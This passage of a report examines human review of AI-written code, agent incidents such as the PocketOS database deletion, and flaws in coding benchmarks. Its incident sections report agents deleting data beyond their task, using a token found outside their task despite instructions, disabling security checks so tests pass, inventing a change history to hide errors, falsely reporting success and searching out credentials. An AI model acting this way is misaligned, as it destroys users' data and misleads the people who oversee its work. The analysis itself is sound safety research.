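Some code is wrong only because of a rule that appears nowhere in it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test with five Python functions, each breaking one convention of its field. One divided an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days when the convention was to use the actual number of days. Language model reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of these bugs, depending on how visible the error was in the code. A flat tax rate, for instance, looked suspicious from the arithmetic alone. The test was small and didn't involve people, but a person who doesn't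 know the convention has the same problem.

Rytilahti, Puhtila and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Problems Are Nails, Not All Tools Should Be Hammers* that people with no technical background may be able to judge only the finished product. The clerk could confirm that the two tax totals now agree, but not that the tax is right.

Seeing the original request helps some reviewers. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed Python files in which some code was labelled with the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen used the prompt, either to check the code against it or to understand the code. But a prompt is a weak standard if it leaves out requirements, as the request for a retry module did.

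### Finding the error

The best-known experiment on this is now mostly of historical interest. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, about 85% of them students, up to two hours for short programming tasks with security risks. They randomly assigned 33 people to work with an assistant built on Codex and the other 14 to work without it. Those with the assistant had to judge its suggestions as well as write code.

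| **Task** | **Secure answers with the assistant** | **Secure answers without it** |
|---|---|---|
| **Encrypt and decrypt a text** | 21% | 43% |
| **Sign a message** | 3% | 21% |
| **Open files from one folder only** | 12% | 29% |
| **Add an entry to a database** | 36% | 50% |
| **Format a number in C** | 21% | 14% |

Each person in the smaller group accounts for seven percentage points, so the results for single tasks are imprecise. Across all five tasks, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

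The file task shows how an insecure answer can look right. One participant accepted a check that a file's path began with "/safedir", the permitted folder. The path "/safedir/../payroll" passes this check, but the two dots mean "go up a level", so the path leads out of the folder. The function works on every ordinary file, so testing whether it works would not expose the flaw.

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it. Among people with the assistant, those who gave insecure answers to the file task rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who gave secure answers. People who knew more about security may have both trusted the assistant less and written better code, so trust may not have caused the mistakes.

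Later evidence on the code itself is mixed. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than people without one. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their C task. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes a study of 2,315 pieces of code that GPT models had written for developers. The study found 56 vulnerabilities and concluded that such code was about as likely to be vulnerable as code written by people. But Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori found more high-risk vulnerabilities in the output of three models than in human code (*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, 2025). All these models are obsolete, and people's confidence in better ones is presumably justified more often.

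People were overconfident in computed results before language models existed. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites studies in which spreadsheet users were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. Merely seeing a spreadsheet produce values made them more confident in it. Beginning programmers have assumed that a model's code was correct even after being warned that it might contain bugs.

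Professionals seem more wary, though their wariness may not improve their reading. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, people had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as machine-written and showed the same passages to other participants without the label. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the most complex passage. That counts against the idea that people automatically relax when they think a machine wrote the code. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which suggests that they read it in no more detail.

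Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't score whether anyone found them. Records of real pull requests can't supply a detection rate either, because nobody knows how many errors the patches contained.

### Time and the power to refuse

Agents increase the amount of code to review much faster than firms can add reviewers. Dubach relays figures from the vendor Faros AI, which tracked more than 10,000 developers until June 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and the average pull request grew by 154%. Together these increases imply about five times as much code to review, while review time rose by 91%. Teams that use AI heavily may also differ from others in other ways, and the review time may include time spent waiting.

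Each change can also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than when reviewing human-written code. Studies disagree about whether agents' pull requests merge faster than people's. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found similar review times for the two, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster in every quarter, though the effect size was negligible.

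SRLabs reports that 96% of developers told Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, that they didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Lack of time would explain this gap better than automation bias does.

Reviewers of open-source projects do reject some of agents' work. Osmani reports that the maintainers of the OCaml programming language rejected a 13,000-line pull request because nobody had the capacity to review it, not necessarily because the code was bad. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests, compared with 91.0% of people's. Most rejections were for reasons related to the project, such as someone else having already made the change. Of the agents' accepted pull requests, 54.9% were merged without revision, but most of people's were too, so the figure isn't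 a sign that reviewers were especially lenient towards agents.

An employee with a deadline may find it harder to refuse an agent's work than a volunteer maintainer does. A reviewer who first sees the work after it has merged can only undo it, perhaps too late.

### Rising approval rates

Reviewers approve more of agents' work as they gain experience with it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second half. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly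 the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient overall.

Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation under a growing workload better than justified trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the code more would have kept inspecting it as closely. That inference is weak, because someone with good reason to trust an agent may sensibly inspect its work less, and better code would attract fewer comments even if inspected just as closely. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code improved.

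*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, found that their comments were no less informative than before. The comments stayed about as varied and as specific about the code. The reviewers may still have read less carefully, since a reviewer who misses an error leaves no comment about it.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a trend that looks more encouraging. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for pull requests written by people. The paper describes this as the opposite of the habituation result, but both can be true, because more agent pull requests may get a reviewer while each reviewer does less.

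The reviewer is often the person who gave the agent the task. This person was the only reviewer of 40.1% of agents' pull requests, whereas the author was the only reviewer of 21.5% of people's. Agents' work therefore gets less independent review than people's, unless the person who gave the task counts as independent, in which case it gets more. That person knows best what the request meant, but may have overlooked the same requirement as the agent.

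### Understanding code that a model wrote

Reviewers need to understand code well enough to find mistakes, and many developers learn to do that by writing code and fixing their own errors. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at Anthropic on how AI assistance affects this learning. In the experiment, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help.

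The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), so a random person from the unassisted group would outscore a random person from the assisted group about 70% of the time. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, unlike in some productivity trials. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test a skill close to what a reviewer does. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned by resolving errors themselves. The median participant encountered three errors without the assistant and one with it.

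Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| **Use of the assistant** | **People** | **Average time** | **Average quiz score** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had it write code, then asked about the code** | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| **Asked for code and explanations together** | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| **Asked only about concepts** | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| **Had it write everything** | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
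| **Asked questions at first, then delegated** | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| **Relied on it to find and fix errors** | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions. The experiment lasted about an hour, and nobody needed the library for their job. It shows that the assistant reduced how much people learned about a new tool, but it does not show that experienced developers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect with coding agents, which require even less participation.

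*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar pattern over a longer period. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those linked to two elite competitions. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who requested AI help did worse once it was gone. People in both studies chose how much to use AI, and those who were struggling may have used it more.

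*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that in controlled experiments, people repeatedly perform better with AI, but the same or worse when they later work without it. The outcome depends heavily on how people interact with the AI, and the evidence doesn't establish that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

### Redesigning review

Defenders of human review reply that it can work if teams change how they do it, for example by asking agents for smaller changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which larger changes merged less often and met more friction, whichever agent wrote them. But harder jobs tend to need larger changes, so this doesn't show that splitting a change helps reviewers find errors. Splitting can even hide errors. If one pull request changes how invoices round tax and another changes the export, each may look right by itself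 even though the totals disagree.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments on AI-assisted decisions in which explanations sometimes made people rely on the AI too much, but reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. This supports tying explanations to tests. A paragraph arguing that the new rounding rule is correct may take as long to verify as the patch itself. A test in which three items at $1.04 produce 30 cents of tax before the patch and 31 after takes a minute to follow, although the reviewer still has to know which figure the law requires. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that people may also approve generated descriptions without checking them, and that one wrong description could cause errors in every later step of an automated review.

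*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on an AI's advice if they must decide before they see it. A code reviewer could similarly write down the expected results for a few inputs before opening the patch. The experiments weren't about code review, so the benefit there is a reasonable guess.

Teams can also concentrate human attention on risky code, such as anything that handles payments or passwords. In the study of 2,315 pieces of code, automatic scanners similarly picked out suspicious passages for people to examine, but they raised so many false alarms that the manual work became the main bottleneck. Concentrating on flagged code may also make reviewers more likely to miss problems elsewhere. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, but they didn't test either.

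The evidence for redesign is therefore mostly indirect, but a firm can test its own reviewers. It could insert known errors into some pull requests, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before merging. If they caught 18 of 30, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 75%.

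## How much damage a failure does

If reviewers catch 60% of wrong patches, the other 40% get through, but this figure counts a misaligned button and a deleted database equally. To compare agents, a firm also needs to know what each kind of failure costs:

expected damage per task = Σ pᵢ × dᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance of failure i and dᵢ is its cost. Suppose one agent fails on 10% of its tasks, and each failure costs $20 to fix. Another fails on 0.1% of its tasks, but each failure costs $50,000. The second agent fails a hundredth as often but does an average of $50 of damage per task, compared with $2 for the first.

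The same mistake can do a little damage or a lot, depending on where the agent makes it. If an agent rounds the tax wrongly in a test copy of the bookkeeping program, the error does almost no harm. If it does so on live invoices, the firm can send corrections, which cost more with every month that nobody notices the error. If the agent can also delete the invoices and their backups, the firm may lose the records it needs to make those corrections.

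### 547 reported incidents

The largest collection of such failures comes from complaints. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, gathered 16,586 issues, the public reports that users file on GitHub, from 13 projects that include Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues looked relevant, which left 789. People then read those and confirmed 547 cases of unintended harm during ordinary use. They graded each case on a five-point scale:

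| **Level** | **Meaning** | **Example** |
|---|---|---|
| **5, critical** | Immediate, irreversible harm | An agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code |
| **4, high** | Severe harm that people can repair with a lot of manual work | An agent invented a history of changes to hide its errors |
| **3, medium** | Silent degradation | An agent disabled security checks so that failing tests would pass |
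| **2, low** | Code that is harder to maintain | An agent restructured code for no good reason |
| **1, negligible** | Trivial matters of style | None given |

They rated 150 incidents critical and 176 high, together 60% of the total. More than 65% of the incidents happened while an agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software, tasks that require it to change things.

One of the critical cases shows how a failure can cost more the longer it goes unnoticed. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month, duplicated other services and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for services that should have cost about $30. Checking the account after a week would have limited the loss to about $90.

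The scale works less well for harm that hasn't happened yet. An agent that disables a security check gets a 3, but if an attacker finds the gap before the developer does, the damage could be far worse than the cloud bill, which got a 5.

People are more likely to report severe failures than mild ones, so the 60% figure doesn't show that most failures are severe. Suppose agents fail 1,000 times and 50 of the failures are severe. If users report 30% of the severe failures and 1% of the mild ones, about 61% of the roughly 25 reports will describe severe failures, even though only 5% of all failures were severe.

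Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the complaints, because nobody counted the tasks that went well. Bug fixing may dominate the reports because people use agents mostly to fix bugs. Al Hasan and Biswas write that the risk of catastrophic failure rises directly with an agent's autonomy, but they concede that they can't determine the probability of failure for any type of task from their data. Most of the reports date from 2025, so they concern older models.

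To measure a failure rate, researchers have to set the tasks themselves and count successes as well as failures. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this with several agents. On tasks that involved deleting a file or moving a function between files, GPT-5 deleted files that nobody had asked it to delete in 24% of runs with the smolagents scaffold and 16.5% with OpenHands. It made no such deletions with either scaffold on tasks that involved only writing a function. GPT-5 is obsolete and many of the tasks made such deletions more likely, so current agents probably do this much less often in ordinary work. The deleted files were in test repositories, so losing them did no harm.

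### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. Crane, who founded PocketOS, published an account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, the company that hosted the database, published another in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both have first-hand knowledge and print the same command, so what the agent did isn't in dispute.

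The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it found a login credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a storage disk. This required a token, a string of characters that lets a program act on a customer's behalf. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway the command, and the deletion took nine seconds.

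When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the volume belonged only to staging and hadn't checked. This explanation fits the command, but it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model writes such explanations the same way it writes any other text. The agent also had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing enforced those instructions.

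Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete volumes. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be limited to a single environment such as staging. He admits that Railway's setup process made the broadest token the easiest to create.

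A token limited to staging would have stopped the deletion. But Crane presumably needed to manage web addresses for the production system, and the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict where a program can act, not what it can do there. A token for production might therefore have been able to delete the volume anyway. Crane needed a token that could only change web addresses.

A delay before deletion would have made the data recoverable whichever token was used. When someone deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours, but when a program requested the deletion, Railway deleted the data immediately. Another customer had already lost a volume this way on April 13. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletions requested by a program were immediate and permanent. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive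 within ten minutes, well within a 48-hour window. Railway has since applied the same delay to programs' requests (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

Some published accounts of the incident need correcting. Crane's post, written before the recovery, says that the backups were deleted with the volume and that the newest usable copy was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway later recovered all the data, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane also says the data is back. The command deleted data, not production code as Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* states. That article also says the developer had given the agent access to production. Nobody did so on purpose, though leaving a powerful token in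 a file the agent could read had the same effect.

Railway recovered everything, but the deletion still did damage. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that could no longer see their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

The evidence for the September incident is weaker. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer described it in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Antipov (2026) gives a detailed retelling in Russian in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, and notes that nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost.

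A developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, a second copy of a project on a Windows computer. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the working project and deleted the files it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer believes the other 48,218 belonged to the project.

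The script treated everything it could reach through the mirror's folder as part of the mirror, and it had permission to delete files outside that folder. It also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date remote copy.

Unlike the agents that falsely report success, this one immediately reported the damage it had done and told the developer to stop and read. But the script had already finished, and it had deleted about 540 files a second, so nobody could have intervened in time.

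Several simple precautions would have helped:

- A dry run, which lists the files a script would delete, would have shown more than seven times as many as the mirror held.
- Renaming the old mirror instead of deleting it would have left the project untouched, because moving a junction doesn't move the folder it leads to.
- A sandbox, which restricts the files a program can change, could have confined the script to the mirror, provided that it checked where each junction led. Claude Code has one, but Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an added Linux system.

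Press reports also differ on whether the project's history could be recovered. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which summarises TechRadar's article, states that it could not. In Antipov's account, the developer lacked only a current remote copy, so an older one may exist. SC Media UK also describes the job as rebuilding a testing environment. The mirror may have been one, but it is hard to tell without the original post.

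OpenAI found a similar mistake in July, when it investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when users had given the model full access without a sandbox. The model tried to point HOME, a setting that names the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

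In all these cases the computer ran the command exactly as written, but the agent was wrong about what the command would affect. Such false premises were the most common kind of decisive error in the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues traced. When a false premise comes just before a deletion, the agent has no later step at which it could recover.

### Flaws that stay hidden

People usually notice a deleted database within minutes. Insecure code can work properly for years before somebody exploits it.

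A typical flaw is a missing authorization check. Suppose an agent adds a page to the bookkeeping program where customers can view their invoices, and customer 77 opens invoice 1042. The program confirms that the customer has logged in and then asks the database for the invoice with that number. The first query below does this, while the second also requires the invoice to belong to the customer:

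```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = 1042;
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = 1042 AND customer_id = 77;
```

With the first query, customer 77 can change the number in the page's address to 1043 and read someone else's invoice. A script making ten requests a second could copy 50,000 invoices in under an hour and a half. A test in which customers open their own invoices passes with either query. Restoring a backup doesn't make stolen data private again.

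Complaints are a poor guide to how common such flaws are, since users can report only what they notice. Al Hasan and Biswas found insecure code in 41 of their 547 incidents and destructive operations in 134. In one of the 41, an agent described code as ready for production when it contained 16 serious flaws that would let an attacker send commands to the database through an input field.

In *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler and colleagues had models write the server side of web applications in 392 tasks, then attacked the programs. The best model wrote working code for 62% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could break into about half of each model's working programs.

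*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) gave agents 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 61% of them, but that code was also secure for only 10.5% of the requests, so about five in six of its working solutions were vulnerable. This doesn't show that the agent is worse than human programmers, because the researchers chose requests for which people had originally written vulnerable code.

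All these models are obsolete, and both benchmarks concentrate on code where security flaws are likely, so neither measures how often current agents introduce such flaws in everyday work. The comparisons with human code described earlier also used older models, and their results conflict on whether models' code is less secure than people's.

Firms that use agents may end up with more security flaws even if agents' code is as secure as people's, because they produce more code. Chen and Stratton estimated a 30% rise in lines written. If flaws per line stay the same, that means 30% more flaws, unless the firm also finds and fixes them faster.

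Agents can create a security problem without writing any code. In one reported incident, a developer asked an agent to find out why a service was refusing a request. The agent searched the computer for credentials, found some in a configuration file and sent them with its own request, which left them in an outside service's logs. The PocketOS agent also searched for a credential when it met an obstacle. The owner of a leaked credential can cancel it, so the damage depends on how soon the owner learns of the leak.

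### Limits on what an agent can do

Crane argues that the services an agent uses have to enforce its limits, because a model may ignore written instructions. His own case supports this. Do and colleagues also conclude that prompts alone won't fix the problem. They gave agents special-purpose tools along with written guidelines, which reduced unwanted behaviour by 52% with smolagents and 32% with OpenHands. But they changed both at once, so those figures don't show how much the tools contributed.

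A better model makes failures rarer, whereas a limit on access reduces the damage when a failure happens anyway. Each safeguard covers only some kinds of damage, so a firm usually needs several:

| **Safeguard** | **What it limits** | **PocketOS deletion** | **Junction deletion** | **Missing authorization check** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scoped credential** | What a program can do with a token | Prevents it, if the token can't delete volumes | No effect, since the script needed no token | Little effect, since the page needs access to every invoice |
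| **Sandbox** | Which files and networks a command can reach | Prevents it, if it hides the token or blocks the request | Prevents it, if it checks where junctions lead | No effect |
| **Backup out of the agent's reach** | How much is lost for good | Limits the loss to recent changes | Limits the loss to recent changes | No effect on copied data |
| **Staged release** | How many people a bad change affects at first | No effect, since no release was involved | No effect | Reduces the number of customers exposed at first |

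Credentials are safer if they expire quickly. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents to Railway through a service that issues short-lived tokens, keeps none on the developer's disk and offers only a fixed set of actions. He overstates the protection when he claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, because an agent can still apply a permitted action to the wrong project.

Sandboxes protect only people who turn them on, and many turn them off because an agent that keeps stopping to ask for permission is slow. A sandbox also may not have prevented every reported loss. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user writes that the Documents folder on a friend's Mac lost its contents in September on the day they installed Codex, with full access switched off. The timing alone doesn't show that Codex deleted the files.

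A backup is out of the agent's reach only if no credential the agent can find allows deleting it. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes an option that continuously copies changes to separate storage and can rebuild the database as it stood at a chosen moment. The guide also recommends practising a restore, since nobody knows whether an untested backup works. Backups are less useful against errors that go unnoticed. If a patch miscalculates tax for 60 days and the firm keeps backups for 30, every backup contains the error. The 48-hour delay likewise can't help a firm that notices the deletion on the third day.

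In a staged release, a firm gives a change to a few customers first. Suppose the retry module from the earlier example duplicates 1% of payments and the firm handles 10,000 payments a day. A full release would produce 100 duplicate charges on the first day, while a release to 2% of customers would produce about two. But two duplicates are easier to miss than 100, so the firm has to compare charges with orders during the trial instead of waiting for customers to complain.

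## What benchmark scores show about real work

To estimate the expected damage from an agent's failures, a firm needs to know how often the agent will fail at the firm's own jobs. The easiest figure to get is a published benchmark score. A score's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what people take it to measure, which for the firm is fitness for a particular job.

Suppose an agent solves 95% of a benchmark's bug reports. The firm can expect it to solve about 95% of its own only if four things are true:

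- The benchmark's tasks are representative of the firm's jobs.
- The grader is right, so work passes when the firm could use it and fails when it couldn't.
- The model didn't see the answers in training.
- The test conditions, such as the scaffold, the budget and the chance to ask questions, match those at the firm.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 27% took at least some tasks from easily available material, such as existing exams. Exams taken without a calculator use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on one doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

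### How SWE-bench Verified gets its tasks

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 Python tasks that Mehta and others drew on, looks much better by these standards because its bug reports are real. It comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that pairs reports from 12 open-source projects with the pull requests that resolved them. An agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and its patch must pass every test in two hidden sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and are there to catch damage to other features.

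Some of these tasks were unfair because the report was vague or the tests accepted only one particular solution. So in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers judging each task independently, and kept 500.

The selection made the grading fairer but the tasks less typical of programming work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and that 87% are bug fixes. The reviewers expected an experienced engineer to need less than an hour for about 90% of the tasks and more than four hours for only three tasks. The clerk's request about the tax would probably have been too vague to pass the review. A high score is therefore weak evidence about how an agent handles requests like the clerk's.

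### Faulty tests

By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Anthropic figures collected by R&D World (2026). Four months earlier, OpenAI had stopped reporting its own scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision with an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

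| **Fault** | **Tasks** | **Share of the 138** |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow tests, which demand details of implementation that the description doesn't mention** | 49 | 35.5% |
| **Wide tests, which check features that the description doesn't mention** | 26 | 18.8% |
| **Other faults** | 7 | 5.1% |

One task was to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type hints in its diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the task description, so a correct patch that names its function something else fails. In another task, the original pull request fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The tests check all three fixes, but the task description covers only one of the bugs.

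The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which were ones o3 had trouble with. But the 82 faulty tasks among them mean that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated.

An agent that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score no more than 83.6%. Fable 5's score corresponds to 475 solved tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. A strong model may sometimes guess a missing name from a project's conventions, but it may also have seen the answer before.

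### Answers seen in training

Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or answers were in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid here because the projects, the reports and the fixes are all public. OpenAI tested for it by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

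A model that can recite a fix when prompted for it doesn't necessarily use that knowledge when solving the task. OpenAI has one piece of more direct evidence that this can happen. The tests for a Django task require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

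The Astropy bug is evidence that exposure doesn't guarantee success. Claude Opus 4.5 could quote the lines that the accepted fix deleted, yet Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed what appears to be the same task in all five of Mehta's runs. The comparison is only suggestive because these are different models. The task may also be a poor test of comprehension. Brand and Denain mention a bug report whose writer suggested a warning about a future change, but the accepted fix didn't include one. If that is the Astropy report, the agents that added a warning were following the writer's suggestion.

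OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination adds. Any such points don't predict how well a model will fix bugs in a firm's private code, because no model has seen the fixes to those bugs.

### The replacement benchmark

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In the audit, agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, marking 200 as broken. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, marked 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

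The second audit also examined tests that were too weak. Engineers chose low coverage, which lets an incomplete fix pass, as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. The first audit was unlikely to find many of these tests because it looked at tasks that a model often failed, and weak tests make tasks easier to pass.

The two kinds of error partly cancel out in an average, which can make a bad grader look accurate. If an agent really solves a share a of the tasks, and the tests reject a share r of good patches and accept a share w of bad ones, then

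reported score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

Suppose the tests reject 10% of good patches and accept 25% of bad ones:

| **Really solved** | **Reported score** | **Share of passing patches that are bad** |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44.5% | 39% |
| 70% | 70.5% | 11% |
| 90% | 83.5% | 3% |

The middle score is almost exactly right, although one in nine of the patches counted toward it is bad. These tests also give the weak agent too high a score and the strong one too low a score, so a real difference of 60 points appears as only 39.

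### What maintainers would merge

Projects require more of a patch than passing tests. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified which agent-written patches they would accept. They reviewed 296 pull requests from five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

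Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 original human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR treated 68% as the best rate an agent could reach and divided the agents' merge rates by it. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. Either way, roughly half or more of the patches that passed the tests were not ready to merge.

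The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches:

- Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own.
- Some broke other code.
- Some were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

How much the gap matters to a firm depends on which of these problems causes it. Clumsy code may be acceptable in a script that will be run once, but a patch that doesn't fix the bug is useless. The mix of problems varied by model. METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models, and that most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality.

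METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write patches that maintainers would merge. The agents had one attempt each and no reviewer feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. The original patches had presumably already been revised this way, so 68% is a demanding baseline for a first draft. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

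METR also checked whether the automatic tests had rejected correct patches. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's count of 82 faulty tasks, but OpenAI's engineers judged whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether it had actually done so. An agent's patch can fail an unfair test and also be wrong. The sample is also small, and with one case in 27 the true rate could be as high as 19%.

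The 24-point gap can't reliably be subtracted from a current model's score, because it was measured with older models on three projects, and newer models may write code that maintainers like better. METR found some evidence that automatic scores were rising faster than merge rates, but it considers that evidence weak, and the difference largely disappeared when METR counted only the best model at each date.

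Test conditions also affect scores. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold, and that DeepSeek R1 scored 33% in their setup and 57.6% in its developer's. A firm that runs the same model in another scaffold may get quite different results.

### The Remote Labor Index

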